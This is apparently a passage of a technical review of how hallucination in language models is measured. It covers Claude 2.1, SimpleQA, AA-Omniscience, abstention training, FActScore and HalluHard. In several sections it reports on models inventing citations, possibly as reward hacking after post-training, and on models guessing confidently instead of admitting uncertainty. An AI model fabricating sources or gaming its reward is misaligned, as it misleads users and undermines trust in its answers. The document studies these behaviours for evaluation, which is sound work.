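### Fewer false statements from Claude 2.1

Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 provide an earlier comparison in which the training data seems to have changed little. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (21 November 2023) reported a "2x decrease in false statements" compared with Claude 2, which had launched four months earlier. Claude 2.1 was not a new base model, so the improvement probably came from post-training, not from pretraining on more recent text.

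Anthropic's technical appendix describes a closed-book test of 150 open-ended questions on a wide range of topics. Many were so difficult or specific that Anthropic didn't expect an ordinary language model to answer them correctly. Graders used a rubric that separated false claims from admissions of uncertainty, rather than counting only correct answers. For one question about Bolivia, they marked "Montero" as incorrect and "I'm not sure" as uncertain. Claude 2.1 was significantly more likely than Claude 2 to decline to answer instead of giving incorrect information.

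Anthropic also tested how accurately Claude 2.1 used long documents. The model gave 30% fewer incorrect answers, and it mistakenly concluded that a document supported a claim only a quarter to a third as often. These tests measure faithfulness to a supplied text, so they show little about what the model could recall from training. Anthropic described them as at an early stage.

Anthropic ran these tests internally and chose factual questions that probe known weaknesses in current models, so false statements may not have halved in ordinary use. The result also doesn't measure how many correct answers Claude 2.1 lost by declining more often. The training data may also have changed slightly, since post-training can add some newer facts. Still, this comparison is cleaner than the one between Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, and it suggests that a developer can greatly reduce false statements without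 updating the pretraining data.

### Does scoring cause the guessing?

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A benchmark doesn't change a model's weights unless developers also train on it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* therefore predicts that new scoring rules will affect training only where a benchmark is also used as training data. This seems too narrow, because benchmarks usually influence models indirectly, when developers use scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which models to release. Nobody has measured how strong this indirect effect is.

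Post-training can also reward guessing without any benchmark. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate chatbot replies often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference. Language models that grade replies tend to favour long ones and can mark a fluent falsehood as correct. A developer who changed the scoring of every benchmark might therefore still train a model to guess.

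In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the effect of incentives from that of missing knowledge. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. The study used 900 questions that called for citations to well-known works, obscure works or works that do not exist. If models invent citations only because they can't recall real ones, they should behave similarly when asked for obscure and nonexistent works, but their behaviour might differ if training has rewarded them for appearing to have sources.

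Naboulsi compared base models, which had only been pretrained, with post-trained versions of the same models. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Explicitly asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not, on average, in base models, and the effects in the two kinds of model differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for longer answers had a smaller effect than asking for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

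However, the increase after post-training wasn't concentrated in the questions where Naboulsi had predicted the most invention. Ordinary instruction-following could also explain the results, because post-training makes a model more likely to try to supply sources when asked. Naboulsi answers "possibly, but not proven" to the question of whether reward hacking is the cause, and says that proving it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

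### Confident errors

Scoring incentives explain why a model gives an answer even when it assigns that answer a low probability, but not why it assigns a high probability to a wrong one. If a model gives a 90% probability to the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, a 75% confidence threshold will not stop it from answering. Kim and colleagues likewise found that most errors still counted as hallucinations when the instructions allowed "I don't know". The pretraining theorems of Kalai and colleagues partly explain why models assign high probabilities to wrong answers.

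A threshold also works only if the model can judge its own chance of being right. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 SimpleQA questions and stated the scoring rule with each one. The models abstained more often at higher thresholds, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four averaged below zero. At the 3-point penalty, answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The negative averages there mean that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were correct.

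In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) report that leading models almost never abstained on tests of mathematics, medicine and science, even when the instructions warned of severe penalties for errors. They suggest that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none, but this is too strong as a general claim, because the four models in the SimpleQA experiment did respond to stated penalties. The type of question may matter, since models may detect that they lack an obscure fact more reliably than they detect errors in their reasoning. In a study by Ren and colleagues, cited by Naboulsi, prompts that allowed models to abstain raised the abstention rate on difficult science questions from 0% to 27.3%.

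*I-CALM* (2026) also uses prompts that state the rewards and penalties, to encourage the model to abstain without retraining it. This would let users of a closed model make it more cautious, if the model responds to such instructions.

### What abstention costs

A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is useless. Kalai and colleagues measured a less extreme version of this trade-off with the same four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. These prompts did not mention how the answers would be scored. The error and abstention rates in the table follow from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point or so because of rounding:

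| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Abstained, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, while Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer correct answers and 19 fewer wrong ones. All four models would score lower on an accuracy leaderboard, but higher with a penalty of 1 point per error. Someone who plans to act on an answer without checking it would probably welcome this trade-off, while someone who wants leads to investigate might prefer the guesses.

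When the prompts stated the scoring rule, the consistency check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers changed the procedure for that case, making the models choose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues note that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912".

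### Training models to abstain

Developers can also build the penalty into training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, software checks each answer and sets the reward. If correct answers earn 1 and everything else earns 0, this method rewards guessing just as an accuracy benchmark does, but the reward directly affects the model's weights.

Mohamadi and colleagues replaced this reward with one that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. The penalty λ corresponds to *L* in the exam formula, so λ = 3 makes answering worthwhile only above a 75% chance of being right. In experiments on logic puzzles, models trained with high penalties abstained more often than those trained with low ones. Each model did best under the penalty used to train it, so a developer has to decide how cautious the model should be.

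An invented example shows why the cost of caution rises. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of answering 40 of them correctly, a 60% chance on another 30, and a 10% chance on the last 30. If it judges these chances perfectly and training makes it follow the incentives exactly, the results will be:

| Penalty for an error | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 41 | 0 |
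| 1 | 56 | 14 | 30 |
| 3 | 38 | 2 | 60 |

The penalty of 1 prevents 27 errors but also removes three correct answers. Raising it to 3 prevents another 12 errors but removes 18 more correct answers. A real model would usually do worse, because it can't perfectly estimate its chance of being correct.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests rewarding models for saying "I don't know". Across several models and datasets, the size of this reward controlled how much accuracy the models lost in exchange for fewer hallucinations. In Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, teaching a model to say "I don't know" lowered its accuracy by about seven percentage points.

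*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) divides test questions by whether the model answered them correctly before abstention training, to separate useful caution from lost knowledge. After training, the model should still answer the "known" questions correctly and decline the "unknown" ones. But a lucky guess makes a question count as known, so a model that later declines it will seem to have lost knowledge.

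A developer who trains a model on newer text would have to sort the questions into known and unknown again, because the model could now answer some that it couldn't before. Without further training on the re-sorted questions, the model might keep declining ones it had become able to answer.

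## Measuring wrong answers to short factual questions

Closed-book tests with short answers can help show whether a model has learned new facts or only changed how often it guesses. Researchers ask the model thousands of questions and compare each reply with a known answer. The same replies can produce a "hallucination rate" of 30% or 60%, depending on what the researchers divide the number of errors by.

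### Choosing the questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time and was available by 31 December 2023. A question had to specify "which city" or "which company", for instance, instead of just asking "where". A second trainer then answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if the two answers matched.

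The questions also had to be hard. Each trainer saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to drop the question unless at least one reply was wrong. SimpleQA is therefore useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how often a chatbot misinforms people. GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 61% of the questions, but its error rate on the questions people usually ask is presumably much lower.

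Some of the reference answers are doubtful too. After a third trainer answered a sample of 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. For example, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in two different years.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found more problems with the original SimpleQA set. It includes 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, so a model that knows this one subject gains almost three percentage points. The researchers removed near-duplicates, questions whose sources conflicted, and questions that relied on websites whose owners restrict AI companies' use of their content. This left 1,000 questions.

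At several stages they favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. This keeps the test difficult but probably disadvantages those models and their close relatives. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored significantly lower on the new set than on the old one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, although the selection also relied on Gemini 2.0 Flash's wrong answers.

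*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a closed-book test that starts from questions many users have shown an interest in and requires Wikipedia to support every answer. The models have therefore probably trained on the relevant text, so a wrong answer suggests a failure of recall rather than missing data.

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the company Artificial Analysis, focuses on professional knowledge. GPT-5 wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 also filtered the questions and revised ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 could bias the test if the wording suits GPT-5 models.

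### Grading the answers

A second language model usually grades each reply, given the question and the reference answer. SimpleQA uses three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 with each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades.

Hedged replies are the hardest to grade. SimpleQA counts a hedged reply as incorrect if it settles on a wrong answer, so "I think it may be 1912" is an error when the year was 1911. Kim and colleagues would class that reply as expressed uncertainty instead. A SimpleQA error rate therefore includes some wrong answers that the model did not present as fact.

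Haas and colleagues looked for other replies that the grader marks unreliably. They had it grade each reply ten times at a high temperature, then read the replies whose grades varied most. Its grades were inconsistent for replies that added correct but unnecessary details, and for replies claiming that the requested information didn't exist. It also had trouble with approximate numbers. When asked how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, one model answered 2,111,532. The reference answer was 2,111,578, and the original grader marked the reply incorrect.

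The revised benchmark specifies an acceptable range for such numbers. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points on the same 1,073 questions. The new instructions also count a reply that lists several candidates as not attempted unless it settles on one, so a model cannot earn credit by naming every plausible answer.

AA-Omniscience adds a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail. For example, "25" is partially correct when the reference answer for the energy content of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per ton. The grading instructions are not entirely consistent about numbers. Under them, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. It is unclear how many grades this affects.

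The tests also give models different instructions. AA-Omniscience tells a model that saying it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Even so, all but one of the 36 models in the original study attempted at least 65% of the questions.

### Three error rates from one set of answers

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and declines 20. Its errors are:

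- 30% of all the questions, which is how often someone asking them would get a wrong answer;
- 37.5% of the 80 questions it attempted, which is how often an answer is wrong once the model has given one;
- 60% of the 50 questions it did not answer correctly, which is how often it gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

Reports use "hallucination rate" for more than one of these figures, and they can move in different directions. The next table starts with this model and changes the outcome of ten questions at a time:

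| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors, of all questions | Errors, of those attempted | Errors, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30% | 37.5% | 60% |
| It corrects 10 wrong answers | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| It learns 10 answers it used to decline to give | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 33% | 75% |
| It declines 10 questions it used to get wrong | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20% | 29% | 40% |

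In the third row, the model has learned ten facts and makes no new errors, but the last rate rises from 60% to 75%. This is because the ten questions have left the denominator, so the 30 wrong answers are divided by 40 instead of 50. An update with newer training data could have this effect, and anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that the update had made the model worse.

SimpleQA Verified shows how far apart the rates can be in practice. These error rates follow from the accuracy and attempt rates that Haas and colleagues published:

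| Model | Right | Errors, of all questions | Errors, of those attempted | Errors, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 44% | 44% | 98% |
| o3 | 52% | 48% | 48% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 44% | 46% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 23% | 74% | 76% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19% | 16% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17% | 23% | 57% | 28% |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are about equally reliable when they answer, with 46% and 44% of their attempts wrong. But Claude Opus 4 attempted only 36% of the questions, so it gave wrong answers to a much smaller share of the full set. A user who wants facts would prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro, while one who mainly wants to avoid false statements would prefer Claude Opus 4. With 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus three points, so the order of o3 and GPT-5 by accuracy is weak evidence that one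 is more accurate than the other.

#### Combining the results into one score

SimpleQA's usual summary is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It simplifies to:

F = 2 × correct ÷ (all questions + questions attempted)

The model with 50 right answers and 80 attempts would have an F-score of 100 ÷ 180, or 56%. The F-score penalizes errors only lightly. In OpenAI's original results, GPT-4o mini scored 8.6% and Claude 3 Haiku 8.2%, although GPT-4o mini answered 90.5% of the questions wrongly and Claude 3 Haiku only 19.6%. Under the formula, answering another question raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current F-score. For a model at 38%, even a 20% chance is enough. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this kind of loophole and suggest penalizing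 wrong answers instead.

SimpleQA can also be used to measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When asked for a best guess and a percentage of confidence, models consistently overstated how likely they were to be right. In another test, models answered the same question 100 times. The more often a model gave its most frequent answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct, and for OpenAI's o1-preview the answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. A model's consistency can therefore be a better guide to whether it is right than the confidence it states.

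### What AA-Omniscience reports

Jackson and colleagues adopted a penalty for wrong answers. With *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, their two main measures are:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and the model with 50 right and 30 wrong answers would score 20. A program that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. The hallucination rate, like the last column in the tables above, gives errors as a share of the questions that the model did not answer fully correctly. Multiplying it by the share of questions not answered fully correctly gives errors as a share of all questions.

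In November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22%. Leaving out partially correct answers, somewhat more than half of the answers each model gave were wrong.

Artificial Analysis has since revised the test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once without tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the new version, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy and that most models score lower as a result. It now calls the index a "net score". As of 1 November 2026, the leaders depended on the measure:

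| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it must have given wrong answers to about 22% of all questions. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%, despite its record accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon had a far lower rate but did not reach the top three by net score, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, and its score and rate imply an accuracy of about 59%.

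A low hallucination rate alone is little evidence of how much a model knows. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate on the older version of the test, at 1%. A rate this low means that the model declined nearly every question it couldn't answer, and a model that small presumably couldn't answer many.

#### Rates that lose their denominator

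Secondary reports often quote these figures without the denominator, and sometimes with the wrong one. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 post on the developer blog arrowtsx.dev, cites Artificial Analysis for a hallucination rate of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The post correctly explains that this is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. A reader who missed that explanation might think 94% of DeepSeek's answers were false. If, hypothetically, the model had answered 40% of the questions correctly, it would have given wrong answers to about 56% of all the questions.

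*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a much lower figure than the 11% on Artificial Analysis's page. Artificial Analysis may have changed its result in the days between, but 4.2% looks more like the 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. It is also close to Carbon's errors as a share of all questions, about 4.6%. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, so 11% is the safer figure to use.

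According to the same article, a Grok model hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed 22% for a version of Grok 4.20, but as a share of the questions the model hadn't answered correctly. If Grok had answered half the questions correctly, it would have hallucinated on 11% of all questions.

Even the original Artificial Analysis page probably contained an error in March 2026, when it listed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus. In the November 2025 paper, the model had an accuracy of 36% and an index of 4.8, which is possible only if it answered about 31% of the questions wrong.

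### Comparing one generation of models with the next

OpenAI's reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, provide a well-known example of errors rising from one generation to the next. OpenAI tested them on PersonQA, its own set of questions about publicly available facts concerning people. Its system card for o3 and o4-mini, the report that accompanied their release in April 2025, gave these results:

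| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI lists a training cutoff of October 2023 for o1 and June 2024 for o3 and o4-mini. The two models with newer data made two to three times as many errors as o1. o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, and OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong. If the percentages are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 left 8%. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. It said more research was needed to explain the difference between o1 and o3.

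The fall in abstentions doesn't fully explain the rise in errors, because errors also rose as a share of the questions attempted, from about 25% for o1 to 36% for o3. That share could rise without any loss of knowledge if o3 tried harder questions that o1 declined. Telling both models to make a best guess at every question would have helped to test this, as it did when Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini with GPT-5-mini.

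A weaker version of this pattern appears in Anthropic's comparison of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 5, in which the newer model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. If both models were asked the same questions, errors rose as a share of all questions and of questions not answered correctly. Errors as a share of attempted questions could have risen or fallen, and readers would need that share to judge whether an answer from the newer model deserves more trust.

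AA-Omniscience allows longer comparisons. The table combines published scores with figures calculated from them:

| Model | Date of the results | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
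| GPT-5.5 | April and June 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 40% | 7% | 85% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate comes from arrowtsx.dev. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro follow from its index of 13 and its 14-point accuracy lead over Grok 4, both from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

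Newer Claude and GPT models answered many more questions correctly and made fewer errors overall, but their hallucination rates rose. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus but gives fewer wrong answers. It seldom declined to answer, so when it didn't know an answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Gemini 3 Flash behaved similarly. Its accuracy was 54% in March 2026, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* put its hallucination rate at 91%.

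Google's models changed in a different way. Gemini 4 Carbon was only about six points more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, but it answered just 5% of all questions incorrectly, compared with about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of that difference was made up by replies that declined to answer or were partially correct. The two models were tested on different question sets, and Carbon's, version 1.1, is harder, so its gain in knowledge was probably larger than six points. But extra knowledge alone would have produced correct answers rather than abstentions, so Google must have made the model much more willing to decline, most likely in post-training.

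#### How much could newer data explain?

Newer data probably had little direct effect on these results, because the tests contain few recent facts. Every SimpleQA question was answerable by the end of 2023, so models whose training data ends in 2024 or 2026 have all had a chance to learn the answers. This rule keeps the answers from going out of date, but it also means that SimpleQA can't measure the main benefit of a later cutoff, which is knowledge of more recent facts.

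AA-Omniscience has the same limitation to a lesser degree. Jackson and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of its original questions first became answerable in 2025. Accuracy rose by 31 points from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1, and facts that first appeared in 2025 can account for less than two of those points.

Newer data could also have helped indirectly, by repeating old facts that were rare in the earlier data. Developers find better sources and change how they filter them from year to year. The published scores can't separate these effects from those of other changes between model generations.

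Model size is one such change. Among models with published weights, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's first place for accuracy might reflect its three trillion parameters and the computing used in pretraining. The amount of reasoning can also matter, and Artificial Analysis lists some models several times at different reasoning settings. Even without a new base model, post-training can change how readily a model declines to answer, as it did with Claude 2.1.

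The tests also change. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a grading model in August 2026, which changed most models' scores on its overall intelligence index by less than a point. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46, although most models' scores fell. The model's results carry the label "Default Fallback", which suggests that another model may have answered some of the questions. These factors could easily explain a difference of two or three points, but not a 31-point improvement.

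### A comparison that would isolate the cutoff

To measure the effect of newer data, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in the date when their training text ends. They would need the same architecture, number of parameters, filtering rules and post-training procedure, as well as the same amount of computing. The developer could then ask both models closed-book questions about three groups of facts. Suppose the data for one model ends in January 2025 and for the other in January 2026:

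| When the fact became public | Which models could have learned it? | What a difference in wrong answers would show |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | Both | Whether newer text improves or harms recall of older facts |
| During 2025 | Only the newer one | The direct benefit of a later cutoff |
| After January 2026 | Neither | Whether newer text changes how readily the model guesses |

Each question should specify a date. The developer would record right, wrong and declined answers separately, then repeat the test with the models told to make a best guess. If the newer model made fewer errors in the ordinary test but gave the same number of correct answers when told to guess, it would have become more cautious without learning more. Each group would need roughly 4,000 questions to reliably detect a difference of two percentage points at an error rate of around 30%.

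Keeping the amount of training text equal is difficult. A newer model trained on an extra year of text has more data as well as later data, but if the developer removes older text to make room, the model may lose some older facts. Training two newer models, one with the extra text added to the old and one with it replacing some of the old, would separate the two effects.

Post-training raises a similar problem, because the two models should learn to decline different questions. The fairest approach would be to post-train each model separately with the same procedure and test both before and after.

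No developer appears to have published such a comparison for a large chatbot, probably because pretraining even one extra model at that scale is very expensive. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues did something similar with small models of 1.5 billion parameters, pretraining them on web text collected at different times. The models performed worse when the training and test data came from different periods, and later fine-tuning didn't remove the gap. Their tests of data age used tasks such as classifying news articles and tweets, so they don't measure how often a chatbot with newer data would give a wrong answer instead of declining.

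## Measuring long answers, citations and answers based on web search

People often ask chatbots for explanations, biographies or legal background, and one reply can contain dozens of statements, some right and some wrong. A single grade would hide which statements are wrong, so researchers split the reply into claims and check each one. Some tests also let the model search the web, which gives it newer text than any training set contains. Search usually lowers the error rate, but models still misread pages and cite them for claims the pages don't contain.

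### Splitting a reply into claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that later tests have adapted. The method splits a reply into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and checks each against a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

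Suppose a chatbot writes this about an invented bridge: "The Harrow Bridge is a steel arch by the engineer Ada Lund. It opened in 1912, is 240 metres long and carries a railway." The paragraph makes five claims, which a checker compares with an encyclopaedia article:

| Claim | Does the article support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is a steel arch | Yes | Yes |
| Ada Lund designed it | Yes | Yes |
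| It opened in 1912 | No, the article gives 1911 | No |
| It is 240 metres long | Yes | Yes |
| It carries a railway | No, the article doesn't mention one | Yes |

The article supports three of the five claims, so the paragraph's FActScore is 60%. Only one claim is false, so the paragraph's actual error rate is 20%. The difference comes from the claim about the railway, which is true but missing from the article.

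A model's overall FActScore is the average of its scores on the prompts it answers. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the reference supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the reference doesn't contradict or repeat itself. Treating every claim as equally important is a large simplification, since a wrong dose in a medical answer counts no more than a wrong publication date. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions.

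Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. One of them, PerplexityAI, used a search engine. Human annotators corrected a draft list of claims from each biography, and a second group checked the claims against Wikipedia. The last two rows of the table follow from the published figures:

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
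| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Claims that Wikipedia did not support | 43% | 32% | 12% |
| Irrelevant claims | 14% | 10% | 16% |

Irrelevant claims also lower the score. PerplexityAI scored 71.5%, and more than half of the shortfall was irrelevant material, much of which it had copied from search results. The score therefore doesn't mean that 28.5% of its claims were false.

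Making a chatbot's answers longer can give users more false statements even if the error rate per claim stays the same. In the table, ChatGPT had a lower rate of unsupported claims than InstructGPT, but it wrote longer biographies, so both systems averaged about 11 unsupported claims per biography. If 5% of a chatbot's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, a five-claim paragraph has a 23% chance of containing at least one error. A 40-claim biography has an 87% chance and contains two errors on average.

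FActScore also ignores omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less or by declining to write about obscure people, whom models get wrong most often. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who appeared most often in pretraining text to 16% for the rarest. PerplexityAI's score fell by half, even though it could look people up.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so researchers soon automated it. Min and colleagues had software retrieve Wikipedia passages and a language model judge whether they supported each claim. SAFE, a 2024 successor, replaced Wikipedia with Google. For each claim, a language model writes a series of search queries, reads the short extracts that Google returns, and decides whether they support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that these extracts often leave out the passage needed to judge the claim, especially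 if it is deep inside a technical paper.

### Checking against a document or against the world

Summarisation tests use the same approach, but the judge checks the model's summary only against the source document. These tests therefore measure faithfulness rather than factuality. A summary of the encyclopaedia article would lose marks for mentioning the railway, even though the railway exists.

The training cutoff should matter little in these tests, because the document contains everything the model needs. Models have become good at the easier versions. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often they hallucinate in summaries, replaced its original documents with a harder set after the leading models' scores bunched at the top.

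Besides its closed-book test, Google's FACTS benchmark has separate tests for supplied documents and web search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists these accuracy scores from its launch:

| Model | Supplied documents | Closed-book | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |

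Claude Opus 4.5 was 46 points behind Gemini 3 Pro in the closed-book test but 11 points behind with web search. Search seems to make up for much of what a model can't recall or declines to guess. The tests use different questions, so the scores don't show how much search would have helped on the same questions. None of the three models reached 70% with supplied documents, where newer training data would have helped little.

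### How HalluHard works

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard, released in February 2026, to be difficult even for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions in four subjects:

- **Law (250 questions).** Most come from an earlier study of AI legal research tools. A language model wrote another 50 based on past bar exams.
- **Research (250).** GPT-5-mini wrote these from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000.
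- **Medical guidelines (250).** GPT-5-mini wrote these from guidelines that were public before 2023.
- **Programming (200).** These cover Python, Scala, R and Elixir.

Each conversation has three turns. The model answers an opening question and then two follow-ups, each written by a second language model after reading the conversation so far. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text.

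In the first three subjects, software extracts the claims that have a citation and selects up to five from each reply. An automatic judge then makes two checks:

1. **The reference check** asks whether the source exists and matches the details in the citation.
2. **The content check** asks whether the source fully supports the claim.

The judge can run up to five rounds of searches per claim and, unlike SAFE, can read the full text of web pages and PDF files. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. Fan and colleagues therefore use "hallucination" for unsupported claims, some of which may be true.

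They illustrate the content check with a claim about SimpleQA that cites the right paper but describes the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference check succeeds because the paper exists, but the content check fails because OpenAI required answers that would not change over time.

Suppose the chatbot had cited a source for every claim in the bridge paragraph, and we applied the two checks. If the source for the length doesn't exist, that claim fails, although the length is correct. If the source for the opening date exists but gives 1911, that claim fails too. If a real history of the bridge mentions the railway, the railway claim passes. Two of the five claims then fail, as they did against the encyclopaedia, but not the same two.

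Programming replies rarely cite sources, so the judge checks them for packages, functions and installation commands that do not exist. It marks the whole reply as a hallucination if it finds even one such error.

### HalluHard's results

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the first three subjects and all 200 programming questions. That gave up to 1,500 claims per subject and 600 programming replies for each model. The table shows hallucination rates for some of the models:

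| Model | Average | Programming | Law | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 36.8% | 46.4% | 72.7% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
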